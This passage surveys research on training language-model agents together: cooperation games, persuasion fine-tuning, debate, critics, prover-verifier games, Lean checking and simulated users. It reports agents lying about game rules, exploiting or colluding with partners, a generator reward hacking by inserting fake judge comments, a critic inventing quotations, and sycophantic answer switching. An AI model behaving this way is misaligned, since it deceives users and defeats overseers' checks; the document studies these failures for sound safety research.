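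One of the games, Trust-and-Split, requires the players to talk. In each round, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who values the coins more. The players exchange one message each, then say at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the coins are divided in proportion to their requests. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50 points each over many rounds. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

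To train more cooperative agents, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage is how much better a move turned out than the agent could have expected. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's move at time $t$ in proportion to its own advantage, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage, $\gamma$ discounts the past and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well the game has gone for agent 1 so far.

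Suppose a move lowers agent 1's score by one point and raises its partner's by two, and take $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as 1 for simplicity. If agent 1's past advantages add up to +1, the total is $-1+2\times1=1$, so training encourages the generous move. If they add up to −1, the total is $-1-2=-3$, so training discourages it. The agent learns to help a partner when past play has gone well for it and to stop helping when it has gone badly, much like tit-for-tat.

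The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. "Greedy" agents were trained only on their own reward, and "cooperators" on the sum of both players' rewards.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
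| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperators did best among themselves but were easy to exploit. Advantage Alignment agents did somewhat less well among themselves but were better protected against greedy partners. When the researchers trained a new selfish agent against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned that cooperating brought the highest reward. A selfish agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model running with little reasoning, instead learned to lie. It sometimes said that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins.

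Piche and colleagues also had their agents play against stored earlier versions of themselves. This helped in one game when combined with Advantage Alignment, but without that extra term the agents became greedy in every run. Past versions of a greedy agent may offer too little variety, whereas Weis and colleagues' random strategies include some that reward cooperation.

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and the same settings failed completely on a model from another family. Training also requires access to the partner's advantages, which competing companies would be unlikely to share. An agent that can influence how others learn may also use that ability for its own gain rather than mutual benefit. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and averaged a payoff of 1, while an agent trained to influence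 an ordinary learner averaged 3.96.

### Cooperation with unfamiliar models

An agent will often have to deal with models that its developers did not train. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent could persuade such models to cooperate. In their game, two teams of five agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and each team discusses every move before voting on it. The researchers fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-14B, on a larger model's arguments for cooperation.

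A team of unmodified agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Cooperation rose to 62.2% with one fine-tuned agent and four unmodified ones, and to 95.6% with five fine-tuned agents. When the single fine-tuned agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation was only 38%, so its arguments mattered more than its extra vote. Some of the effect lasted after unmodified agents replaced the fine-tuned ones. In teams that had reached full cooperation with three fine-tuned agents, cooperation fell only to 82.5% after the replacement.

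The fine-tuned model also did well in Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents must trade to survive. When told to exploit others, a population of 100 fine-tuned agents completed 91.5% of trades, compared with 21.6% for 100 unmodified agents given the same instruction. Cooperation spread much less easily here, because agents met only in pairs. Even when half the population was fine-tuned, neutral unmodified agents completed only 38.2% of trades with one another, compared with 34.8% when none was.

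Hsing and colleagues then made a version of the training data that argued for defection. Placing one agent trained on it among unmodified Llama models cut their cooperation from 62% to 13%, so the unmodified models could be persuaded to defect as well as to cooperate.

### Does cooperation show good character?

Most of the agents in these experiments learned to cooperate because their partners could retaliate, which made cooperation more rewarding. They often took advantage of partners that could not retaliate, so the results don't show that agents trained among varied partners learn to treat others well. Weis and colleagues' agents mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not respond like tit-for-tat. Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with their equals and extorted naive learners. Piche and colleagues' agents earned 44.9 points against partners that always cooperated,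 while those partners earned 37.1. A person who trusts an agent and cannot check its work is in much the same position as the partners that could not retaliate.

Retaliation also becomes harder in larger groups. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies only two-player games because a player there knows exactly who defected and can punish them directly. In a group of ten, a player that defects in response to one cheater also harms the eight others.

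Agents that are good at cooperating may also be good at colluding. The payoffs in these games measure only how the players fare, so two sellers that keep prices high together are cooperating in the same sense as two agents that share a river fairly. Two agents that review each other's work could both earn more by overlooking each other's mistakes. The abilities that sustain useful agreements, such as recognising a willing partner and punishing betrayal, would also help them sustain this one.

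A disposition can outlast the reason it developed. Human fairness may have evolved because it benefited those who practiced it, yet many people are fair to strangers they will never meet again. Some language models also cooperate when it brings them no benefit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, scripted partners ensured that every contribution was a loss, yet no model stopped contributing. Hsing and colleagues removed retaliation-based arguments from their training data, and the resulting agents traded reliably even when instructed to exploit others. Developers can also make it in an agent's interest to treat others well even if they cannot retaliate. *CoopEval* (2026) lists reputation, mediation and contracts among the mechanisms that researchers have studied.

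Social training can also affect more than moves in a game. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that training on prosocial or antisocial descriptions of AI users changed models' stated beliefs and personality trait scores. In one experiment, groups had to keep a shared resource going for twelve months. Seven of the 15 mixed groups with prosocially trained members succeeded, while none of those with antisocially trained members did. However, better professed values did not ensure that a group could manage the resource, since all 15 groups made up entirely of prosocially trained agents failed.

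This evidence answers only part of the objection. Models can cooperate with partners that cannot retaliate, but those that did had learned to from examples or earlier post-training, not from playing for reward in a mixed population. Their generosity may also be a fixed habit rather than concern for others. *SODE* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions can remain so cooperative that others exploit them, while reasoning models may abandon cooperation for short-term gains. To find out whether a mixed population had produced anything like good character, a developer would have to test the agents with partners that cannot retaliate, and in situations where the agents could gain together at an outsider's expense.

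## How debaters, critics and formal checkers are trained

Agents that cooperate well can still confirm one another's mistakes. Developers therefore train some agents to criticise others, argue against them before a judge, or restate their claims in a form that a program can check.

### Debating to answer and training to debate

In the usual form of multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own for a round or two, and take a majority vote. This changes none of their parameters, so a developer can do it with any finished model, but each question takes several times as much computation, and models untrained for debate often do it badly. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, found that agents often gave up a correct answer for a peer's confident but wrong one. The rate of this sycophancy averaged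 above 28% among smaller models. On one mathematics test, a prompt requiring agents to add a new reasoning step before changing their answer cut the rate from 28% to 13%.

Training agents to debate changes their parameters. Some methods train agents to reach the right answer together, while others train them to beat an opponent in front of a judge.

### Generators and critics from one base model

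Subramaniam and colleagues train their generators and critics, all copies of one base model, on separate data. With three of each, a round of training runs as follows:

1. Each generator answers every training question on its own.
2. Each critic reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a revised answer.
3. The most common revised answer becomes the target. There is no answer key.
4. Each generator trains on those of its own answers that match the target.
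5. Each critic trains on its own exchanges that ended at the target. Some of these began with a matching answer and some with a different one, and the developers choose the proportions.

When asked for 4 + 3 × 6 + 5 − 2 × 7, which equals 13, the third generator might add 4 and 3 before multiplying and get 33. The third critic could then read the other answers and switch to 13.

| | Generator's answer | Critic's answer | Generator trains on | Critic trains on |
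|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 13 | 13 | its own solution | keeping an answer |
| Second pair | 13 | 13 | its own solution | keeping an answer |
| Third pair | 33 | 13 | nothing | correcting an answer |

The first two generators may have reached 13 by different routes. Each trains only on its own route, which is how the method is supposed to keep the group varied.

Subramaniam and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics problems, with these accuracies (%):

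| Base model | Alone | Debate without training | Debate after one round of training | Debate after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 66.0 |
| Mistral | 16.6 | 18.2 | 22.5 | 28.2 |

When the researchers instead trained a single model on the answers that matched the majority, accuracy peaked after one round and then fell. The advantage of separate training was small at first. After one round with Phi-3, a debate among copies of the single trained model scored 56.8%, two points below a debate among separately trained models, which is within the margin of error. Separate training scored higher with all four base models, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the later rounds.

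They measured variety in two ways. The improbability a critic assigned to the other critics' answers rose over the five rounds. The difference in meaning between answers held steady, whereas it dropped sharply for the single model. Both measures capture behavioural diversity, but the critics could still reason differently and make the same mistakes on the same questions.

The method also requires a lot of memory because it trains and runs several full copies of the model. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest sharing weights between the copies. Adapters would do this, but they would also limit how much the copies could diverge.

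### When the majority is wrong

Now suppose that the first two generators answer 33 and only the third gives the correct answer, 13. The third critic switches to 33 after seeing the others' answers, so 33 becomes the target. The first two generators then train on a wrong solution, and the third gets no training example from the question. The third critic's data record its switch as a successful correction, so the critic learns to abandon a right answer when others disagree.

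Many recent methods use the same signal with a single model. They sample many answers to a question and reward those that match the most common one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways in which such a vote can go wrong. The sample may be unlucky, or the model's most likely answer may itself be wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability $\rho$, the chance that a vote among $m$ samples misses the model's own most likely answer is at most

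$$e^{-2m(\rho-\frac12)^2}.$$

More samples therefore make the vote a more reliable guide to the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the model is right 60% of the time, the vote is wrong in about 35% of cases with 3 samples, 13% with 31 and 2% with 101. If it is right 40% of the time, those figures become 65%, 87% and 98%. Without outside information, the two cases look alike, because the majority tends to be the same size in both.

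The error then reinforces itself. As *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, rewarding the popular wrong answer makes it more common in the next batch and the next vote more decisive. The share of questions with a wrong majority also rises sharply with difficulty, so the signal is worst on the problems where a model has most to learn. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for treating a wrong majority as a fixed property of a question, when it can develop during training.

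GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training algorithm, makes weak majorities especially harmful. It scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for the same question and dividing by the standard deviation. If a fraction $f$ of the answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded answer scores $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. That is 0.33 when 90% agree and 1.73 when only 25% do, so each rewarded answer is reinforced about five times as strongly when agreement is weak. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore withholds the reward unless the leading answer has strong support and a clear margin over the next.

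To remedy this, Wang and colleagues train more cautiously on questions where the vote is split. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it addresses only unlucky samples, not confident wrong majorities. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaces the vote count with a network that links answers by agreement, similar reasoning and confidence. Under some conditions, a small but tightly connected group of correct answers can outweigh a larger wrong one. This helps only if wrong answers are less tightly connected than right ones, and agents from one base model may well reach the same wrong answer by the same reasoning.

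### Rewards that look beyond the vote

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, replace the vote with a scorer, a separate model that they train to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Several models discuss a question over $T$ rounds and learn together by reinforcement learning. Leaving aside chance, agent $a$'s reward for its answer $s_{t,a}$ in round $t$ is

$$R_{t,a}=\frac{V(s_{t,a})+\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\bar V_{t'}}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}},$$

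where $V$ is the scorer's estimate, $\bar V_{t'}$ is the whole group's average score in a later round, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Suppose there are two rounds and $\gamma=1$. An agent whose first answer scores only 0.2 but helps the group to an average of 0.9 earns 0.55. An agent whose first answer scores 0.6, after which the group averages 0.4, earns 0.5. A flawed but useful idea can thus earn more than a better answer that leads nowhere.

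Park and colleagues argue that the agents must learn together for this to work. In a simplified game, each agent either contributes a partial idea, which scores poorly by itself (say 0.3), or works alone (say 0.6). If enough agents contribute, all of them get the full score of 1. In the two-round version, contributing is worthwhile only if the partner contributes at least $(0.6-0.3)/(1-0.6)=75\%$ of the time. An agent that trains with a fixed partner who contributes 70% of the time will therefore learn to work alone. In longer simulated games, agents with fixed partners mostly avoided contributing, while pairs that learned together contributed far more.

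Fictitious Co-Play froze its partners because it had a different aim, which was to train agents that could adapt to strangers. A team that learns together may instead develop private conventions. The scorer is another weak point because it is a learned model, and agents can discover answers that it scores too highly.

Training can also reward a critic for being right where others are wrong. In *MADA-RL* (2026), the main part of a critic's training signal is twice the difference between its own correctness, 1 or 0, and the generators' average accuracy on that question. If one generator in three is right, a correct critic gets $2(1-\tfrac13)\approx1.33$. If all three are right, a correct critic gets 0 and a wrong one gets −2. If all three are wrong, a correct critic gets 2 and a wrong one gets 0, so joining a shared mistake carries no penalty. This is one of the few rewards that directly encourage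 error diversity. However, it requires an answer key during training and cannot reward a correction that no critic produces.

A single shared reward can produce a division of labour. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to summarise Reddit posts, one briefly and the other at length. Both received the same reward, which rose when the two summaries had suitable lengths, similar vocabulary and enough linking words. After training, the pair earned 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 36.7% for a single untrained model. Much of that gap may come from training on the reward, since none of the comparison systems had been trained on it. The reward also doesn't measure whether the summaries are accurate.

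### Folding the debate back into one model

Running several separately trained models takes more memory and computation than running one. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train one model to play every part. The model solves a problem eight times. The program then picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, shows the model both in random order and prompts it for a final answer. The model is rewarded for first attempts and final answers only when they match an answer key, so a common mistake gets no reward.

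They then had five copies of the model debate for one round. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four sets of mathematics problems for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the same problems | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| Training with self-debate | 56.7 | 61.6 | +4.9 |

Debate helped the second model but not the first. Liu and colleagues explain that if agents merely move towards what their peers say, some switch from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so on average they become no more likely to be correct. Agents gain only by examining the arguments, which training with conflicting solutions teaches the model to do. The gain shrinks with each round, and the agents' answers grow more alike, which makes voting less useful. On three of the four problem sets, accuracy rose in the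 early rounds and then declined.

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Debate-Train-Evolve, trains models without an answer key. Several agents debate each question, the program extracts the final answer and the most useful reasoning, and one model trains by GRPO, mainly to match the group's answer. The improved model then replaces its earlier version in the group, and the cycle can repeat. On GSM-Plus, a set of deliberately tricky word problems, six models gained 8.9 points on average from one cycle. Each one, answering alone, also did better than the three-agent debate without training, by 2.4 points on average, so a developer can get slightly more than the benefit of a debate while generating only one answer.

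The second cycle added almost nothing. Models with at least 7 billion parameters gained no more than 0.8 points and more often lost a little, while the smallest model lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the losses in small models to forgetting. They reduced these losses by sampling less randomly in later cycles, which also makes the answers less varied.

This early plateau resembles what Subramaniam and colleagues saw when they trained a single model, although the methods differ too much for a close comparison. The plateau probably occurs because the training target keeps a debate's conclusion but drops the disagreement that made the debate useful. Copies of the resulting model share every parameter, so their answers can differ only through random sampling and prompts. Srivastava and colleagues found that teams from different model families beat teams of identical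 models when the members were about equally capable. Distilling such a team into one model may improve that model, but a group of its copies would lack the mix of model families that helped the team.

### Debate before a judge

Collaborative debaters look for an answer they can agree on, while adversarial debaters compete for a verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adversarial debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two agents train by self-play in a zero-sum game. They take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that lying becomes a losing strategy, because a person who cannot check a long argument may still be able to check the one step that an opponent attacks.

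Early results with language models were modest. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained. The debaters did not choose which side to argue, so the experiment measured the judges' accuracy and did not test whether training improves a model's own answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the second question at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A generator solves a mathematics problem and a critic attacks the solution. One model plays both parts and learns from both. A smaller model, which does not learn, judges by voting eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the fraction $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic's is $1-r$, so six votes out of eight give the generator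 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained a generator with the same judge but no critic.

The lone generator soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets more reward by exploiting errors in the reward than by doing the task. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak.

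Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. A generator rewarded using an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The steadier accuracy may matter more than the two extra points, because on a task without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

Training did not make the critic honest. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques that won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics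 will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to very short responses. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply undid part of the damage, though it had made no difference with the ordinary judge.

It is less certain that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. In preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. But Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gould and others that approximated training by picking the best of many sampled responses. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic by self-play added little. In another experiment they cite, by Wells and others, generators became more accurate while critics increasingly fooled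 the judge with baseless objections. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models, which may explain their better result.

All of this concerns mathematics, where there is usually a specific error to find. The generator and the critic are the same model, and the judge comes from the same family, so all three may miss the same errors, which debate cannot then expose.

### When a critic helps the judge

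A critic helps only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge uses it well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested both conditions without any training, on programming and logic problems. Using five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, they compared debate with letting one model defend its own answer. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, so it never had to argue for something false.

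In three of the five pairs of critic and judge, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in those pairs by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weighs right and wrong answers equally, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge checked less of the work itself after a critique. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it takes little effort to measure whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones before building a debate system.

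Some benefits of debate may also depend on having a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the difference its title describes in three-round debates. The debaters argued for assigned sides and could not concede, so they had to defend some false statements. If people resist that kind of advocacy better than small models do, training with a small model as judge may understate what debate could do with human judges. However, human judges are far too slow to score every debate in a training run.

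### Provers and verifiers

Unlike the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the verifier in a prover-verifier game is trained. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains a prover to write solutions in two roles. The honest prover tries to convince the verifier of correct solutions, while the "sneaky" prover tries to get incorrect ones accepted. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A prover counts as checkable if it always produces correct and convincing solutions, and no sneaky prover from the same family of models can fool the verifier.

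Restricting the provers to one family of models makes the problem manageable, because the verifier only has to be robust to the kind of model whose answers it will see. But a verifier trained this way learns to catch the tricks that models in that family can find, and a model with a different training history might find others.

Training a model to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the work between two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed, while the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check. In the experiments, this made solutions easier to follow without reducing the system's accuracy. In the game's stable outcomes, the translator's rewrites are checkable and faithful, meaning that they don't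 correct or change the solution itself.

### Formalist agents

The translator's verifier is still a neural network, which an agent can fool. A formalist agent specialises in putting claims into a form that a mechanical verifier can test, such as a set of software tests or a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, its small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic.

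A mechanical verifier provides a check that sibling agents cannot give one another. The kernel rejects a faulty step even if every agent inherited the same mistake and accepts the step. It did not learn from the text that misled them, and it does not change as they train. The code executor in *PopuLoRA* similarly checks predictions about programs. A check can also correct a vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, answers that pass a check with an outside tool count for more, which changes the winning answer on some questions.

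Tests only show that a program works on the cases they include, so a formalist that overlooks an awkward case will pass a program that fails on it. A proof can cover every case but is much harder to write.

Several recent systems pair an agent that reasons in ordinary language with one that writes formal proofs. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) builds on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An informal prover based on Google's Gemini first writes a detailed solution, using one model to generate it and another to check it. The coding agent then translates the solution into Lean, reads the error messages, looks up existing theorems and tries again. Because the prover and the coding agent use models from different companies, they are less likely to share blind spots than models from the same company.

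By April 2026, this system and another, AxiomProver, had each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for university students, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). AxiomProver had also formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as had Aristotle, which adds informal reasoning to a search for formal proofs. *Numina-Lean-Agent* had worked with two human experts to formalise the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, an advanced result.

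These successes support formal checking more than they support training agents together. *Numina-Lean-Agent* gives existing models new tools and a division of labour, but its two sides did not learn from each other. AIProver comes closer to joint training. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes it as improving its model and workflow together, using feedback on whether a proof is valid and whether the formal statement has the intended meaning.

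### Whether the formal claim is the right one

The second kind of feedback is necessary because a verifier checks only the statement it receives. *VALG* (2026) notes that formal proving begins after someone has encoded the statement and its assumptions. The kernel cannot detect errors in that encoding.

Suppose an agent claims that its program sorts any list of numbers, and a formalist writes this as "each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does, because the formalist forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion from them.

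One safeguard is to test a definition before relying on it. *Turing Agent* reports that a system called Theo does this by trying to prove simple consequences that ought to hold. In the sorting example, the list 3, 1 should become 1, 3. The formalist's definition does not imply this, so the proof would fail and reveal the gap. But the agent has to think of the right consequence to test, and if it misunderstood the claim, it may choose ones that fit its misunderstanding.

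If a solver and a formalist from the same base model misread a question in the same way, the formalist will encode the misreading and the proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. A human expert or a model with a different training history is better placed to notice the mistake. Proof checkers also can't help with the many claims that have no agreed formal version, such as claims about which of two policies is fairer.

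## How agents are trained to play roles

Critics and formalists have narrow jobs, but language models can also take on broader roles, such as an impatient customer, a potential charity donor or a cautious adviser. An agent that plays a person can serve as another agent's training partner. Agents may also need to stay in a role when others pressure them to drop it, or change roles when their work changes.

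### Where a role comes from

A developer can write a role into a prompt, train it into a model's weights, or let roles emerge as several agents divide up the work.

Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters. According to *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, a typical prompt gives a simulated user a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes for another size, and a manner, such as being concise. With a different prompt, the same model could play an airline passenger.

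A role trained into a model's weights remains even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Alignment*, Anthropic describes its attempts to train an ideal "assistant" persona into its models. Kwan, Gema and colleagues combine prompting and training in a system of three agents that start from the same base model. A challenger learns to write tasks based on documents, a solver learns to answer them, and a judge grades the answers. The judge's weights stay frozen, so its role comes only from its instructions.

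An emergent role is one that nobody assigns. For example, two agents that share a reward in the cooking game Overcooked may settle into a routine where one fetches onions and the other serves soup, because one happens to stand nearer the onions. Divisions of labour among language models are often less spontaneous. In *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the developers chose the jobs of three agents that together create practice tasks for other models. An "Architect" turns written company policy into rules that a database enforces, a "Set Designer" creates starting situations close to the limits of those rules, and an "Explorer" looks for solutions by trial and error. Training on these tasks raised a model's success rate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems, from 40.7% to 79.5%.

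An emergent role may be useless outside the team that produced it. Developers who want more flexible agents can have them swap roles during training.

### Why assistants play people too uniformly

Reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than people could supply, so developers usually have one language model play the user while another learns to help. The model that plays the user is often an assistant itself. Google Research's *ConvApparel* notes that models trained to be helpful are bad at playing imperfect, easily frustrated people, and that agents trained only with such models may fail with real users.

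*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) shows how much the simulated user can affect an assistant's score. Its researchers trained a model to play users, then had GPT-4o help it with coding and mathematics problems. GPT-4o succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o was prompted to play the user. The assistant was the same in both tests, so the higher score partly reflected a simulated user that was easier to help.

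Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, trace the problem to post-training. They describe human conversation as a mixture of many possible speakers:

$$p(u\mid c)=\int p(u\mid c,z)\,p(z\mid c)\,dz,$$

where $c$ is the conversation so far, $u$ is the next message, and $z$ is the speaker's state, including personality, mood and aims. Suppose a customer has written only that a parcel is late. Many different people could have written this, so $z$ could take many values, and a base model might continue with an angry message, a resigned one or an apologetic one. Post-training teaches a model to answer in one consistent voice, which removes most of the variation in personality.

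To test this, Kang and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models on five collections of conversations. If a model reproduces the range of human messages, real messages should be about as predictable to it as its own. This was nearly true for the base models. The post-trained models' own messages were very predictable to them, and human ones were much less so. The base models also kept more of the variety in people's wording and meaning, but their messages sometimes went off topic or strayed from what the user wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore had a base model write several candidate messages and a post-trained model select one without changing it, and this combination did best overall.

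Using simulators from several companies may not solve the problem. Stanford's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* found that user messages written by GPT-4o-mini were also quite predictable to Qwen3-8B, a model from a different company. Real people's messages varied more and were much less predictable.

### Simulator collapse

A simulated user that suffers from mode collapse nearly always reacts in its most typical way. An agent trained with it learns a narrow strategy that exploits this reaction, and then does badly with other simulators and with real people. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) call this simulator collapse in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*.

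Yu and colleagues also formalise the argument, and its basic logic follows from the definition of a best response. Let $p(z)$ be how often the simulator behaves like a person of type $z$, and $q(z)$ how common such people really are. If $u(\pi,z)$ is the success of policy $\pi$ with that type, training looks for

$$\arg\max_\pi \sum_z p(z)\,u(\pi,z),\qquad\text{while the developer wants}\qquad \arg\max_\pi \sum_z q(z)\,u(\pi,z).$$

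As $p$ concentrates on one type, the trained policy becomes a best response to that type alone, however rare it is among real users.

For example, suppose an agent is trying to raise money for a charity. It can tell every listener a moving story, or it can first ask what the listener cares about and then adapt. One third of real people respond to stories, but the simulator behaves like such a person 90% of the time. With invented success rates, the two strategies compare as follows:

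| Strategy | People who respond to stories | Everyone else | Simulator | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a moving story | 90% | 10% | 82% | 37% |
| Ask first, then adapt | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Training with this simulator favours telling the story, which would do much worse with real users. The problem doesn't show in the reward, which keeps rising as the agent tells its story more often. More training would only reinforce the wrong strategy.

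Simulated people can be very easy to persuade. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared six persuaders, one of which used only trivial arguments. This naive persuader ranked second against one kind of language model playing a person and first against another. It ranked last against a simulated person whose beliefs followed an explicit probability model. That simulation isn't human either, but advanced language models are known to be good at persuading people, so a simulated person who is persuaded more by trivial arguments than by those models is probably unrealistic.

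### Widening the simulator or training several

Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. One of them, Verbalized Sampling, changes how the simulator chooses its messages and requires no extra training. It prompts the simulator for several responses with a probability for each, and the program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Verbalized Sampling*, which attributes much of mode collapse to the people who rate responses for post-training. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their ratings pushes a model toward the most typical responses.

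A simulated donor might list offering to give after hearing the story at 40%, asking how the charity spends its money at 35%, and politely refusing at 25%. In the invented example above, telling a story beats asking first only if the simulator responds to stories more than 75% of the time. Lowering that rate from 90% to 40% therefore makes asking first the better strategy, even though 40% is still above the true rate of one third. The simulator doesn't have to match real people exactly, as long as its reactions vary enough for the better strategy to win. However, it cannot list a reaction that the model would never generate.

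The other remedy, co-training, replaces the single frozen simulator with a population of simulators that learn alongside the agent, so what the agent learns doesn't depend on one simulator's habits. Fictitious Co-Play also uses many partners, but freezes them before the final agent starts to learn. Simulators that keep learning can present new challenges, but they may also drift from human behaviour. If their reward made them too helpful, they would become even easier to please than the original simulator, and if it made them too hostile, no strategy would work.

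Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on three benchmarks: Persuasion for Good, in which the agent asks someone to donate to charity; τ²-bench; and CooperBench, in which coding agents must work together. Compared with training against one simulator, Verbalized Sampling improved success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9%, and co-training improved it by up to 14%. Agents trained with one simulator also came to use less varied strategies, while both remedies preserved that variety.

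A study with real users showed a similar gain. This is stronger evidence than the tests with unfamiliar simulators, because those simulators are also language models and may share the training simulators' habits. Yu and colleagues have released their software for training with populations under the name SCOPE, but it is unrelated to Kwan and colleagues' system of the same name.

### Simulated users with personalities

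Another approach is to give one simulator many personas. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) does this without changing the simulator's weights or the tasks. A program writes ten personas for each task, all with the same goal but different ways of talking. One customer might answer in three words, and another might question everything the agent suggests. The program begins with four traits (terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity), and a language model repeatedly rewrites the program's code to produce better personas.

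Two scores guide the rewriting. One is a classifier's estimate of how human each conversation looks, based on 19 features such as message length and how often the user objects. The other measures how well the personas cover the range of real users. It is the sum of two averages: the distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, and the distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one.

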